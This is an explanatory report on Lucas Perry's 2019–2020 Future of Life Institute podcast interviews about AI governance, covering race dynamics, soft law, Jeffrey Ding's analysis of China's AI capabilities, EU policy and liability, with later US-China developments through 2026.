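# Lucas Perry's AI policy and governance interviews on the Future of Life Institute podcasts

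## The podcast, its host and its first governance interviews

In 2019 and 2020, Lucas Perry recorded long interviews about who should govern artificial intelligence (AI) and how. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published them as podcasts. FLI is a non-profit that tries to reduce extreme risks from powerful technologies, mainly AI, biotechnology and nuclear weapons. It makes grants, runs public education and lobbies the United Nations, the US government and the European Union. It is also known for the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017, an early list of commitments for AI developers, including a commitment to share the benefits of AI widely.

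FLI worries most about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Its concern about AI is mostly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed people at most intellectual tasks, and superintelligence, which would far exceed them. AI alignment is the problem of making such systems pursue the goals and values that people intend. The interviews are about AI governance, meaning the norms, laws, institutions and processes that shape how people develop and use AI.

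Perry's background is in philosophy. He was working on FLI's AI and nuclear weapons projects when he appeared as a guest on its main podcast, which Ariel Conn then hosted, in *AI and the Value Alignment Problem with Meia Chita-Tegmark and Lucas Perry* (Future of Life Institute, 2018). Less than two months later, in April 2018, he launched the AI Alignment Podcast as a series within the main one. FLI counts 29 episodes in the series, which ended in 2020, and Perry went on to host the main podcast. Gus Docker, who hosts it today, probably took over during 2022, since Podm8's list of episodes has a seven-month break that year, between an interview with Daniela and Dario Amodei on 4 March and one with Philip Reiner on 6 October.

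### Perry's three-part division

As a guest in February 2018, Perry set out the scheme he would later use as a host. He divided the alignment problem, taken broadly, into three parts. The technical part is how to build systems that do what people want. The ethical part is which futures people ought to want. The governance part is the political and international setting in which people do the technical and ethical work.

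Governance was part of the scheme because of race dynamics, in which competition to be first tempts each competitor to cut corners on safety. Perry told Conn that the rewards for building AGI first were so large that developers might drop obvious precautions in favor of raw power, and he thought this was probably one of the biggest threats to the whole project. He left open how to split limited money and time among the three parts.

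That September, Perry spoke to the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill in Future of Life Institute's *Moral Uncertainty and the Path to AI Alignment with William MacAskill* (2018). MacAskill wanted humanity to get out of danger and then take a very long time, perhaps a million years, to work out what is morally right. Perry inferred that computer science and global coordination come first and philosophy afterwards. MacAskill accepted that order but still worried most about the philosophy, because he suspected that most people would never ask what is morally right. On this view, governance has to both slow a race and keep society's options open until people have worked out the moral questions.

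Five of Perry's interviews from these years are mainly about governance:

- Jade Leung, head of research and partnerships at the Center for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in Oxford, described the field and its methods on 22 July 2019.
- Jeffrey Ding, who had written a report on China's AI strategy, discussed how strong China's position really was in August 2019.
- Wendell Wallach, an ethicist at Yale, talked about ways to govern a technology that changes faster than the law on 15 November 2019.
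- Nicolas Moës and Jared Brown, who worked on policy in the EU and the United States, argued in February 2020 that today's AI policy matters in the long run.
- Mohamed Abdalla, a doctoral student in Toronto, compared Big Tech's influence over research with Big Tobacco's on 17 November 2020.

A sixth conversation on the same subject, Future of Life Institute's *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O’Keefe* (2020), appeared on the main podcast on 28 February 2020. *The Windfall Clause*, by O’Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), defines the clause as a commitment by AI firms to donate a significant share of any extremely large profits from transformative AI. Firms would make the commitment before anyone knows which of them will earn such profits. Leung was a co-author of the paper.

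Other episodes only touch on governance. The closest ones listed in MyPodcastData's *Explore every episode of the podcast Future of Life Institute Podcast* are from September 2020 and February 2021. In the first, Andrew Critch discussed dangers that arise when many AI developers compete and commercial incentives do not cover safety. In the second, Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn discussed drone swarms, and autonomous weapons as a place to set norms for AI generally. Jaan Tallinn and Bart Selman each spent part of a broad conversation on international coordination in the spring of 2021.

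### Jade Leung on what governance covers

In Future of Life Institute's *On the Governance of AI with Jade Leung* (2019), Leung said that technical safety researchers study how to build advanced AI safely and well, while governance is broadly everything else about humanity's transition to a world with such systems in it. That includes regulation and whatever laboratories, researchers, journalists and campaigners do. Reputation, the flow of money and talented people's choices about where to work all count as levers. She was correcting a common assumption that governance means government, which she thought did harm because firms terrified of regulation were refusing to talk about governance at all.

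With a definition this wide, studying governance sounded to Perry like trying to model all of human civilization. Leung replied that she worked backwards from decisions. A researcher can pick one firm or one part of a government, find out what it will have to decide in the next few years, and do work that might change the decision. A firm might have to decide how openly to publish its research, or how to divide resources between safety and new capabilities. Leung admitted that this method undervalues a lot of good work. Much of GovAI's work at the time was descriptive, such as finding out who controlled the computing power and talent that AI depends on, and she could not say which decision it would influence.

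She regarded AI as a strategic general-purpose technology, one that matters for national security and can change production across a whole economy. In her own research, she looked for historical precedents in American biotechnology, cryptography and aerospace, and was mainly interested in how states and firms competed. Competition leads them to take larger risks and gives them little reason to consider anyone else's interests. This creates some dangers and worsens others. Competition also uses up the time and goodwill people need to design better institutions.

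But Leung objected to the popular claim that the US and China are in a race, and to the claim that safety always reduces performance. She thought that neither was clearly true and that both did damage, since a company that believes the second will treat safety as charity. Her objection to the race claim is in some tension with her research, which was organized around competition, but people who keep saying there is a race may help to start one. Ding's evidence on China is directly relevant to whether there is a race.

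The most useful idea in the Future of Life Institute interview, at least for the conversations that followed, is Leung's alternative to the split between "near-term" and "long-term" problems, which annoyed her. She preferred to sort problems by their stakes, and to look for present ones whose stakes would rise as AI improved. Privacy was her example. People already complain about losing it, so it counts as a near-term issue. But it is also a basic value that societies erode for the sake of efficiency or central control, and more capable AI would let them erode it much further. She saw two reasons to engage with such an issue early. The norms that people settle on for today's narrow systems will stick and carry over to later systems, a path dependence that Moës and Brown would build on. Early work on the small version of a problem also teaches people something about how to handle the large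 one.

Her other example was automation, which starts with lost jobs and may eventually lead to the question of how people should live when the economy no longer needs their labor.

The test's weakness is that it depends on a forecast, and an advocate can present almost any current harm as the small beginning of a catastrophe. Leung wanted a filter that would also rule issues out, but all her examples were issues to take up.

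She was wary of recommending policies. Laws and institutions take a long time to build and are hard to remove, and GovAI was not confident enough in its views to push for many. The windfall clause was an exception that she was ready to discuss in public. This is understandable, since it would bind a firm only if its profits passed a threshold too high for ordinary success to reach. She thought it was too early for governments to set specific rules. She wanted them to build expertise and better relations with researchers and companies, because in her historical cases substantial regulation had mostly followed a public scare, when careful drafting is difficult. She also conceded that governance would happen whether or not cautious people joined in. She said her own community gave too much attention to private laboratories, partly because the people there were familiar and like-minded, and too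 little to governments.

Near the end, Perry asked whether governance might be a bigger problem than alignment. Leung did not think anyone could yet measure the two. She leaned towards governance being harder, but attributed this partly to bias because it was her job. She argued that each depends on the other. Alignment research needs laboratories willing to fund it and a race slow enough to leave time for it, which are both matters of governance. If engineers solved alignment first, governance would shrink to a narrower set of problems, such as who holds the power and wealth that aligned AI creates and how to get through the transition. Technical progress could also help with treaties, because arms control is hard when neither side can verify what the other's systems are designed to do, and more transparent AI would make verification easier.

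Perry ranked deliberate misuse below alignment failures. Leung was not sure she agreed, but she supported his view by pointing out that accidents in biotechnology have caused far more trouble than attacks. Perry doubted how far the comparison could go, because biological weapons are difficult to make and states that want overwhelming force already have nuclear ones.

Leung later worked on both sides of the divide she had described, first at OpenAI and then as chief technology officer of the British government's AI Safety Institute.

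### Wendell Wallach on soft law and coordination

Leung's caution raises the question of when to act if early laws are hard to undo and late ones come after the damage. Wallach had spent years on that question. He and the philosopher Colin Allen had written *Moral Machines*, about building moral decision-making into computers, and he had then written *A Dangerous Master*, about keeping new technologies under control.

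In the Future of Life Institute's *Machine Ethics and AI Governance with Wendell Wallach* (2019), Wallach traced the difficulty to a 1980 book by David Collingridge. In what people now call the Collingridge dilemma, a society can most easily regulate a technology while it is new, but nobody knows then what its effects will be. By the time the effects are clear, the technology is so entrenched that changing its course is very hard. Wallach's example was social media, which had become part of everyday life before most people saw how manipulators could use it against democracy. The dilemma also applies to waiting for confidence before recommending a policy, as Leung wished to do.

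Wallach and Gary Marchant, a specialist in technology law at Arizona State University, proposed what they called governance coordinating committees. Such a committee would act as an issues manager for a field. It would monitor developments, bring the interested parties together and map the problems that nobody was dealing with. For each gap it would go through the possible remedies in a fixed order:

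1. a feasible technical solution;
2. self-governance by companies;
3. soft law, meaning principles, standards and codes without legal force;
4. hard law, meaning binding rules that a government can enforce.

Wallach uses "soft law" broadly, to include laboratory procedures, technical standards from engineering bodies and even the terms of insurance policies. Anyone can propose soft law, and people can drop it when the technology moves on. But rival versions multiply, and there is seldom a penalty for ignoring them. Some do have consequences, however. A firm can lose its insurance or its membership of a professional body, and rules on research with human subjects have some legal backing. Wallach wanted hard law where enforcement really matters.

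The order makes sense as an answer to Collingridge, because a bad standard is much easier to withdraw than a bad statute. It is less convincing where the companies are the problem, because the second step relies on their good faith. A year later, Abdalla told Perry that Big Tech also pays for much of the research that outsiders might use to judge it.

In late 2019 Wallach counted more than 53 lists of AI principles, a form of soft law. China had not been a party to one of the most prominent, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries. Wallach expected the best practices to emerge over time, with each country deciding which to turn into hard law. He thought Europeans would legislate sooner and Americans would hold back for fear of stifling innovation. To provide some loose coordination, he was organizing an International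 Congress for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence in Prague for 16 to 18 April 2020. Six expert workshops would suggest mechanisms beforehand, and the delegates, including Chinese participants and people from poorer countries, would vote on them. The COVID-19 pandemic prevented the congress from meeting on those dates.

Perry had asked how the effort might fail, and whether a country has any reason to share good practice that helps its rivals catch up. Wallach did not really have an answer. He said that the outcome depended on decisions by individual governments, above all on the trade conflict between the US and China, and that everything was "up for grabs". He wanted countries to keep competing, because he thought competition drove innovation, but within some cooperation on ethics and safety. He saw autonomous weapons as an example of how hard even that would be. He believed most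 of the world thought them a bad idea, but security establishments wanted them and there was no treaty.

Wallach thought governance could also fail domestically, and used America's 1.7 million long-haul truck drivers as an example. If automation replaced them over ten years, about 14,000 would lose their jobs every month, and he did not believe the economy could create suitable work at that pace. He suggested a profits tax that would rise as a company cut its workforce, but was unsure what kind of political economy could support such measures.

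Wallach was more reserved about AGI than Perry. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he said it was too speculative for governments to do more than fund research and perhaps monitor dangerous thresholds, and a community outside government was already doing that monitoring. Perry objected that governments would surely be interested in machines with more power than the human species. Wallach's view has dated, and in 2026 the Future of Life Institute podcast, hosted by Docker, included Andrea Miotti's case for a global ban on superintelligence. Wallach's other argument has lasted better. He said institutions built for ordinary AI would already be in place if AGI came near, and could then slow down or steer a dangerous technology. This is close to Leung's reason for working on privacy, though Wallach called it wishful thinking in 2019.

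## Jeffrey Ding on China's AI ambitions

When Perry interviewed him on 16 August 2019, Jeffrey Ding was a doctoral student in international relations at Oxford and GovAI's lead researcher on China. He also wrote ChinAI, a newsletter of translations, because the best Chinese AI researchers read English while most Western ones cannot read Chinese.

In the Future of Life Institute's *China's AI Superpower Dream with Jeffrey Ding* (2019), Perry began by asking why China matters for AI alignment. Ding said China was probably second only to the US in AI, judging by its leading firms, universities and laboratories and by what it could invest in AGI projects. He thought China would matter even if that estimate was too high, because powerful people elsewhere would treat it as a bogeyman, or as a new Sputnik, to justify whatever policies they wanted. In a leaked memo, for example, staff of the US National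 Security Council had argued for centralizing America's 5G network partly on the grounds that China was ahead in AI, without really explaining how AI related to 5G.

If talk of a race can help start one, an accurate picture of China matters for safety. Ding agreed with Perry that most race narratives centered on China, but added that officials in Washington were thinking more about economic and military power than about AGI.

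### The 2017 plan

In July 2017 China's State Council, its cabinet, published the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. Ding (2018), in *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, translated its targets:

| Year | Aim | Output of core AI industry | Output of AI-related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Level with the most advanced countries | 150 billion yuan ($22.5 billion) | 1 trillion yuan ($151 billion) |
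| 2025 | World-leading in some fields | 400 billion yuan ($60 billion) | 5 trillion yuan ($754 billion) |
| 2030 | The world's primary center of AI innovation | 1 trillion yuan ($151 billion) | 10 trillion yuan ($1.5 trillion) |

Perry quoted FLI's summary of the plan, which gave a target of nearly $150 billion "in the next few years". That figure matches the 2020 target only if related products such as smart cars are included. For the core AI industry alone, it is the 2030 target. The plan was still ambitious, since one estimate put the core industry's output at about 15 billion yuan in 2017, and the 2020 target was ten times that.

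Ding did not think the plan had started China's AI boom. Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba had already moved AI to the center of their businesses, and cities had set up their own funds. A month before the plan came out, Tianjin had announced a $5 billion fund. The national government was, in a phrase Ding borrowed from analysts at the think tank New America, "riding the wave". In earlier drives the state had almost built companies from the ground up, but this time it was asking for help from rich firms that did not need its subsidies. Ministries were also competing for control of AI policy, and 15 offices had a role in carrying out the plan.

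The state led more actively where it was the customer, as when provincial police worked with companies on surveillance systems. It could also do a company serious harm. Tencent's games revenue suffered badly when the government banned some titles it considered addictive. But Ding thought managers, not the party, made most decisions at the big firms, though he admitted he had little insight into how party committees and the state's small special shareholdings worked. By 2019 he believed that even his own report had focused too much on the central government, and that he should have looked harder at cities and lesser-known firms such as the speech-recognition company iFlytek.

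### How far behind was China?

People in Washington and the press kept asking who was "ahead in AI". Ding found the question too vague to answer, so he created the AI Potential Index. For each of four drivers of AI development, he averaged measures of a country's share of the world total, then averaged the four drivers with equal weight. A score of 100 would mean that one country completely controlled the technology.

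| Driver | What Ding counted | China | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Semiconductor production; funding for makers of one type of reprogrammable chip | 5.8 | 46.2 |
| Data | Mobile phone users | 20.0 | 5.5 |
| Research | AI experts; presentations at a leading conference | 16.8 | 37.3 |
| Commercial ecosystem | AI companies; investment in 2012–2016; startup funding in 2017 | 25.9 | 41.1 |
| **Index** | Average of the four | **17** | **33** |

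Perry summarized this by saying that China trailed in every driver except data, and that it was about half as capable as the US on all of them. The second claim is wrong and contradicts the first, since only China's average score was about half that of the US. China scored about an eighth as high as the US on hardware, 45% as high on research, 63% as high on the commercial ecosystem, and more than three and a half times as high on data.

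That average depends heavily on the weakest measure. Ding wanted to use each country's share of the world's data, but he could not find a figure for the US, so he used the number of phone users instead. The American figure of 417 million is larger than the country's population, so it must count subscriptions. In the interview, Ding pointed out that the number of phone users doesn't indicate who will lead in self-driving cars. Without the data driver, China's score would be about 16 and America's about 42, a ratio closer to two fifths.

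The index is more useful for testing arguments. Qi Lu, then a senior executive at Baidu, believed that data mattered most and that China's lead in it would outweigh everything else. Ding calculated that data would need more than four times the weight of each other driver for the two countries to score equally. The exact figure is 5.2 times, because China led by 14.5 points on data and trailed by 76.1 points on the other three drivers combined.

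Ding called the index a first attempt, and had since replaced it in written testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. There he compared the countries by scientific inputs and outputs, such as research spending and publications; by layers of the industry, from basic software up to finished applications; and by subfields, such as computer vision and language processing. He concluded that China was not poised to overtake the US.

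The comparison between China and the US varied a lot by subfield. China published 900 patents on facial recognition in 2017, while applicants in the US filed fewer than 150. For military uses, Ding searched patent abstracts from 2003 to 2015 for the words "autonomous" or "unmanned" and found more than seven times as many American patents as Chinese ones. This is thin evidence about military strength, because armies keep their most sensitive work secret and the count stops two years before China's plan. The commission was more alarmed than Ding. In its annual report that November, it warned that Chinese work on AI could undermine American economic leadership and give China an asymmetrical advantage in war, according to TechNode (2019).

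### Arms races and relative gains

Ding disliked the phrase "arms race" because he saw nothing in AI that countries could count the way the US and the Soviet Union counted missiles, or Britain and France counted ironclad warships. If countries were competing at all, he thought, it was to best absorb advances from abroad and spread them through the economy without sacrificing core values. He also thought the phrase hid the ties between countries. American investors had backed 20 deals with Chinese AI startups in 2017, up from 5 the year before, and the South African company Naspers owned a third of Tencent.

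The argument was stronger in 2019 than it is now, because governments have since found that they can count AI chips. American officials decide which ones China may buy. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent named Nvidia's H200 as the most advanced chip allowed. A race also doesn't require both sides to want one. CNAS (2019), a Washington think tank, found that Chinese leaders worried about an AI arms race but mostly thought military use of AI was inevitable and were pursuing it aggressively.

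Ding's other argument, which he credited to his supervisor, was about whether a country should care more about its own gain or its gain relative to a rival's. Suppose Germany can join an AI project with China that is worth 10 points to China and 8 to Germany, and that neither gets anything if nobody joins. If they were the only two countries and cared only about their lead over each other, Germany would refuse, because joining would put it 2 points behind. But Germany also wants to treat its patients, keep its economy going and maintain its position in the European Union, and 8 points would help with all of that. And if it refuses, Britain may take its place, which would leave Germany 10 points behind China and 8 behind Britain, so even a government that cared only about rank would do better to accept.

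Ding applied the same numbers to a hypothetical cancer project between China and the US. He thought American policymakers might reject it, even though it would save many lives, because they could only see a two-player game. He noticed that he and Perry had also used the two-player framing for most of their conversation.

Perry asked whether the points could turn into decisive advantages, such as military ones. Ding said that was part of it and returned to the example of Britain stepping in. His answer left open the case where China could later use its 2-point lead to take more than 8 points from its partner, which would then have been better off without the project. Even then, refusing helps only if nobody else steps in, so a country with this fear has to persuade its allies to refuse too. Ding's reasoning also fails when nobody else can replace the partner, for instance because it alone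 can supply some essential chip.

Ding came close to conceding this near the end of the Future of Life Institute interview. He expected races in industries where high costs leave room for only a few firms, which might include self-driving cars, but not where the product becomes a commodity, as machine translation might. AGI would be the extreme case if its first developer gained overwhelming power, and Perry's listeners cared most about that case.

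Peter Thiel, an early backer of OpenAI, had just published an article that treated AI as a military technology and accused Google of helping China with it. Ding was baffled that someone who had funded work on AGI safety and worried about AI races would write it. He argued that America's military advantage now rests on civilian innovation, and that Google opened laboratories in China to hire people the US immigration system kept out. Such laboratories also let Americans learn about advances made elsewhere. Ding had tracked Chinese doctoral students who held fellowships at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory, and found that many later either stayed with Microsoft in Beijing or moved to the US, where some joined companies such as Facebook and Snapchat. His findings are good evidence about where talent goes, but they don't show how much knowledge from these laboratories reaches the Chinese military,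 which was Thiel's complaint.

### AGI safety in China

Perry asked whether China had anything like FLI or Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Ding thought probably not yet, but his reading had changed his mind a good deal. Zhi-Hua Zhou, a professor at Nanjing University, had argued in an influential publication for computer scientists that researchers should not even touch strong AI, and nobody in Ding's circle had noticed the essay until they went looking. Researchers at Tencent had discussed the Asilomar principles in a book and called for "controlling spells" for AI. Ding mentioned a count of six laboratories in China trying to build AGI, but said that only Tencent and the chip company Horizon Robotics came close, and that neither was near the level of DeepMind or OpenAI.

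His 2018 report had given a bleaker impression. Only one of the more than 150 people at FLI's Asilomar conference worked at a Chinese institution, as did only three of the 3,462 AI and robotics researchers who signed FLI's open letter against autonomous weapons. But these figures measure contact with FLI and are a poor guide to what Chinese researchers think, as Zhou's essay shows.

Perry was more encouraged by the Beijing AI Principles of May 2019, which came from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, leading universities and companies including Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. The 15 principles included benefiting all of humanity, attention to safety, international cooperation and avoiding a malicious AI race. Perry thought the two countries might already share a foundation and only had to put it into practice. Ding replied that principles have no force unless somebody enforces them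 and pays for research and for meetings between the two sides. He expected Chinese firms to pursue profits while professing principles, just as Google, Microsoft and Amazon did. Shared terms could also mislead, since "privacy" in China mostly meant protection from fraud and from companies, and less often from the state, although Ding reminded Perry that American companies and security agencies also violated privacy extensively.

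Ding and Perry agreed on the value of technical standards, which Ding said could solve the "starter pack" type of problem before AGI arrives. One Chinese white paper had proposed ranking machines by intelligence, so that a self-driving car might rank above a smart speaker, and Ding thought such a scale could help people track progress towards AGI. Perry wanted standards for acceptable uses, with autonomous weapons as an early case. Standards gave the two governments something modest to cooperate on, in line with Leung's argument for starting with the small version of a problem. But standards are also a source of competition. Ding had described Tencent's researchers urging China to lead on AI ethics to seize the "strategic high ground", and a hard-fought contest to chair a new international committee on AI standards, which a Huawei director won.

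### The competition in 2025 and 2026

Ding's ranking has held up. According to Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, American developers have built every frontier model since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) put the difference between the two countries' best models at only 2.7%, and Business Today (2026) quoted the Stanford report's conclusion that the gap "has effectively closed". These findings are partly compatible, because a lag of several months can amount to a small difference in scores. But they conflict over whether a Chinese model has ever led, since the Stanford report found that the two countries have traded the lead several times since early 2025. Epoch's index is probably the better guide because it combines measures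 of capability, so one strong result should affect it less.

The method behind Ding's old index looks worse, because China has narrowed the gap in performance while falling much further behind on private investment, one of the inputs he counted. In the Stanford figures, American private investment in AI was $285.9 billion and Chinese private investment was $12.4 billion, a ratio of 23 to 1. In Ding's figures for 2012 to 2016, the ratio was less than 7 to 1. Private investment leaves out state money. Hardware, China's lowest score in 2018, remains its weak point. Bessent told CNBC that China's chip industry was "probably many years behind", though he was defending export controls at the time.

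Ding's focus has moved from who invents AI to who uses it. He argues in *China's AI Implementation Gap* that diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy, matters more than people assume for general-purpose technologies such as AI. He finds that China is weak at diffusion, citing its limited adoption of earlier information technologies, regulatory obstacles and a shortage of skills. The idea was already present in 2019, in his reply to Thiel and in his alternative to the arms race. He discussed it at length with Docker in the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Inside China's AI Strategy*, released on 25 April 2025. Docker also asked about the arms race and attitudes to safety in China.

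Some recent evidence goes against Ding. *China's AI takes off* (Kong, 2026) describes pervasive adoption of AI in Chinese gaming, robotics, self-driving vehicles and smart manufacturing, and The Next Web reported that China installs industrial robots at nine times the American rate. But one would expect China to do well in these industries, and Ding's claim is about the whole economy. The Chinese government seems to share his view of what matters. Trivium China's *The AI Plus initiative* presents a State Council directive as a blueprint for diffusion, which suggests that officials think much is left to do.

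Many analysts in Washington are sure that the race is real. *Two Loops* (2026), a report by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, to which Ding once testified, describes the two countries as "locked in a contest" that will shape the balance of power for decades. Ding never denied that they compete, so the disagreement is over what they are competing for. American Affairs observes that Americans widely see a sprint to AGI, while senior people in China think about AI's potential quite differently. If that is right, American laboratories may be cutting corners to win a race that China has not really entered, which was Ding's worry about the Sputnik story.

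In February 2025 a group of Chinese institutions also launched a body of the kind Perry asked about, the China AI Safety and Development Association, as a counterpart to other countries' safety institutes. How much influence such a body has may depend on the competition between China and the United States. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, find that Chinese policy has swung between control and growth since 2017 as leaders' views of the economy and of China's technological position have changed. A government that feels behind is less willing to regulate, as the American argument that regulation would give China the lead also shows.

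The U.S. and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, they agreed to set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House called the planned talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and promised a meeting by November. Analysts cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) saw no major breakthrough at the summit, but thought its working groups could help stop disputes from escalating. This is about as much as Ding hoped for in 2019, when he said the difficulty with a rising power was managing friction without accidents or miscalculation.

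When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi called for human control of the technology, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent said they also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. He said this had nothing to do with competition, and also that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. A rule requiring human involvement is easier to agree on than most because it gives neither side a lead if both comply, though checking compliance is a separate problem.

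Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed the new curbs among the threats to a fragile détente. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

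## Nicolas Moës and Jared Brown on why current AI policy matters

Perry released his interview with Nicolas Moës and Jared Brown on 18 February 2020, the day before the European Commission published a white paper on regulating AI. Moës, an economist, represented The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, in Brussels. His master's thesis was on designing institutions that stop people from exhausting a shared resource. Brown was FLI's senior adviser for government affairs and had earlier analyzed emergency management for the US Congress. Both worried about AGI but spent their working days on policy for ordinary AI. In the Future of Life Institute's *On the Long-term Importance of Current AI Policy* (2020), Perry asked them why that was worth doing.

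### The case for starting early

Their first reason was timing. AI had spread into many products, and Facebook's influence on recent events had made policymakers panic a little, so a policy window had opened. Officials would ask anyone who knew about AI for a position paper. Governments and other groups had already produced at least 80 sets of principles. Brown thought the OECD's AI Principles mattered most because the US and most of the EU had signed them. The principles aren't binding, but Moës pointed out that the OECD's earlier privacy principles had become a reference point for legislators. A country that didn't want to debate AI for years might write the AI principles into its law.

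Hard law was coming next, and Moës expected the first statutes to limit what later ones could do. Brown said governments seldom revisit a subject more than once every five or even ten years, so someone who arrived with a brilliant idea three years later would probably be too late.

When legislators do return to a subject, they tend to copy earlier text. Moës said that passages on fairness or fundamental rights go almost unchanged from one law into the next. Wording on robustness, value alignment and corrigibility (whether people can correct a system without it resisting) might also be carried over, even if the people who got it included had lost all influence 10 or 15 years later. Brown wanted such text to be "evergreen", meaning adaptable enough to stay useful as AI became more powerful. He admitted that many technology policies instead soon become outdated or harmful.

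Moës also argued that people advising on fairness or privacy in 2020 would have 10 to 20 years of experience by the time much more general systems arrived, and that a newcomer could not simply claim authority then. Specialists who talked only about AGI would seem irrelevant and never get that experience. Very few people in government or policy circles cared about AGI safety, so he thought each extra person could make a large difference. In Brussels, everybody already seemed to know each other. Brown thought there was still some room for others to have influence, though industry was the most powerful player.

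Brown added that policy shapes the world in which AGI arrives, and he asked listeners to consider which versions of that world could cope with it. A third world war, for example, would be a very bad time for a company to develop AGI. He compared some coming decisions on AI to America's decision to use nuclear weapons in 1945, which permanently changed nuclear policy. He also said that a world where governments had completely banned autonomous weapons would be better prepared to deal with AGI than one where armies used them indiscriminately.

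The weapons example is stronger because it includes a mechanism by which governments that manage one difficult agreement learn how to manage the next. The nuclear example only shows that some decisions have enormous consequences. Brown said the crucial decisions on AI would be hard to recognize, whereas the people who decided to drop the bomb knew their decision was momentous.

Moës conceded that it was still politically impossible to raise AGI in Brussels policy discussions, although he had found a couple of policymakers who were keen to talk about it. Most policymakers saw AI as an opportunity. Even on the Commission's expert group, some members wanted to leave fairness and safety to self-regulation. Advocates therefore depend heavily on copying, because if they can't mention AGI, they have to hope that wording meant for ordinary systems will also fit AGI.

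### Brussels, Sacramento and liability

An early European AI law would matter elsewhere because of the Brussels effect, the spread of EU rules beyond the EU. The guests' example was the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Foreign companies follow it to keep access to the European market, and foreign legislators borrow from it. Moës said the European Commission was proud that legislators from countries such as Brazil, Japan and India came to it for the text.

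Brown suggested adding a "Sacramento effect", after California's capital. The California Consumer Privacy Act had replicated much of the GDPR, and as a country California would have the world's sixth or seventh largest economy. He thought the EU and California could together set technology policy far beyond their borders. He wasn't sure this would last, because governments that disliked the two privacy laws might try to legislate first next time. He also didn't answer Moës's question about whether Europe's approach was more likely to lead to beneficial AGI than America's or China's.

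Brown connected liability with safety more closely than he did any other decision governments faced in the near term. If an autonomous vehicle crashes into a school bus, or an algorithm systematically violates a minority's civil rights, the law has to settle whether the developer, the deployer or nobody is responsible. A company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. Brown warned governments against offering AI blanket protection from liability to speed up its adoption, since this would encourage people to hand decisions over to it without question.

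The Commission published a report on safety and liability with its white paper, as eucrim's *Commission* records. In 2024 the EU extended its product liability rules to software. But a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have let consumers claim compensation for harms from AI, was dropped early in the EU's drive to cut regulation, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*.

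### Is it rational to race?

Brown gave the usual safety argument against racing, which Future of Life Institute (2025) repeated five years later. Neither guest accepted that one country's gain from AI had to be another's loss. Moës thought everybody would benefit from safety technology, but he agreed that countries would race for raw capability. He also worried that if the technologies of rival blocs diverged, the blocs would need each other less and have less to lose from open conflict.

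Perry then set safety aside and suggested that racing for capability was rational. A two-player game, invented for this report along with its numbers, can illustrate the disagreement. Each side either takes care or races, and the table gives one side's score.

| Version of the game | Both careful | Races against a careful rival | Careful against a racing rival | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic game | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
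| Penalty of 2 for racing | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Shared danger | 3 | 2 | −1 | −2 |

In the basic game, each side scores one point more by racing than by being careful, whatever the other side does. So both race and score 2, although each would have scored 3 if both had been careful.

Moës's solution was an "institutional entrepreneur" who builds an institution that both sides accept and that enforces their agreement. A penalty of 2 for racing makes care the better choice whatever the rival does, as would any penalty above 1. But someone has to detect the racing and penalize a great power for it. Moës said this would be costly but worth it. He saw The Future Society and FLI as agents of this kind of change, but neither can punish a state.

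Brown argued that whether racing is rational depends on how much risk people see in unaligned AI. If both sides lose 2 points when one of them races and 4 when both do, being careful is again the better choice, this time without enforcement. But both governments have to believe in the danger. A government that doesn't will think it is still playing the basic game and will race, which leaves its careful rival with −1.

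Brown's argument is stronger for accidents that become more likely with each additional racer than for a catastrophe that one laboratory could cause alone, which is what many people who fear AGI have in mind. If a single racer were enough to cause the full loss of 4 points, a side with a racing rival would score −3 by taking care and −2 by racing too. Two sides that trusted each other would still stay careful, but either would race if it expected the other to.

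Both guests drew hope from the Cold War. Brown cited the Pugwash conferences, where American and Soviet scientists met unofficially and built rapport on nuclear and biological security. In diplomacy, Track 2 talks are between private experts, and Track 1.5 talks mix experts with officials. The US National Security Commission on AI had recently recommended such talks with China and Russia. Brown also mentioned a new US defense law that included language on the importance of military dialogues, potentially even with North Korea and Iran.

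His other precedent, the Biological Weapons Convention, shows how much a treaty depends on enforcement. It has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a large weapons program after joining it. Moës admitted that nuclear treaties were far from perfect and that the world had sometimes avoided disaster only because someone had not followed procedure. His organization had held a US-China summit on AI in June 2018 with little trouble over attendance, but he thought tensions had since made it harder for some officials to attend such events.

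### From white paper to AI Act

People concerned about extreme risks did respond to the white paper. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) lists its feedback among its contributions in *Strengthening the European Union AI Act*. GovAI's *Consultation on the European Commission’s White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* warned that accidents and misuse could destroy the trust that European AI companies needed. Maas, Hagerty and Whittlestone, in *Response to the European Commission’s consultation on AI*, welcomed the Commission's effort to make AI trustworthy.

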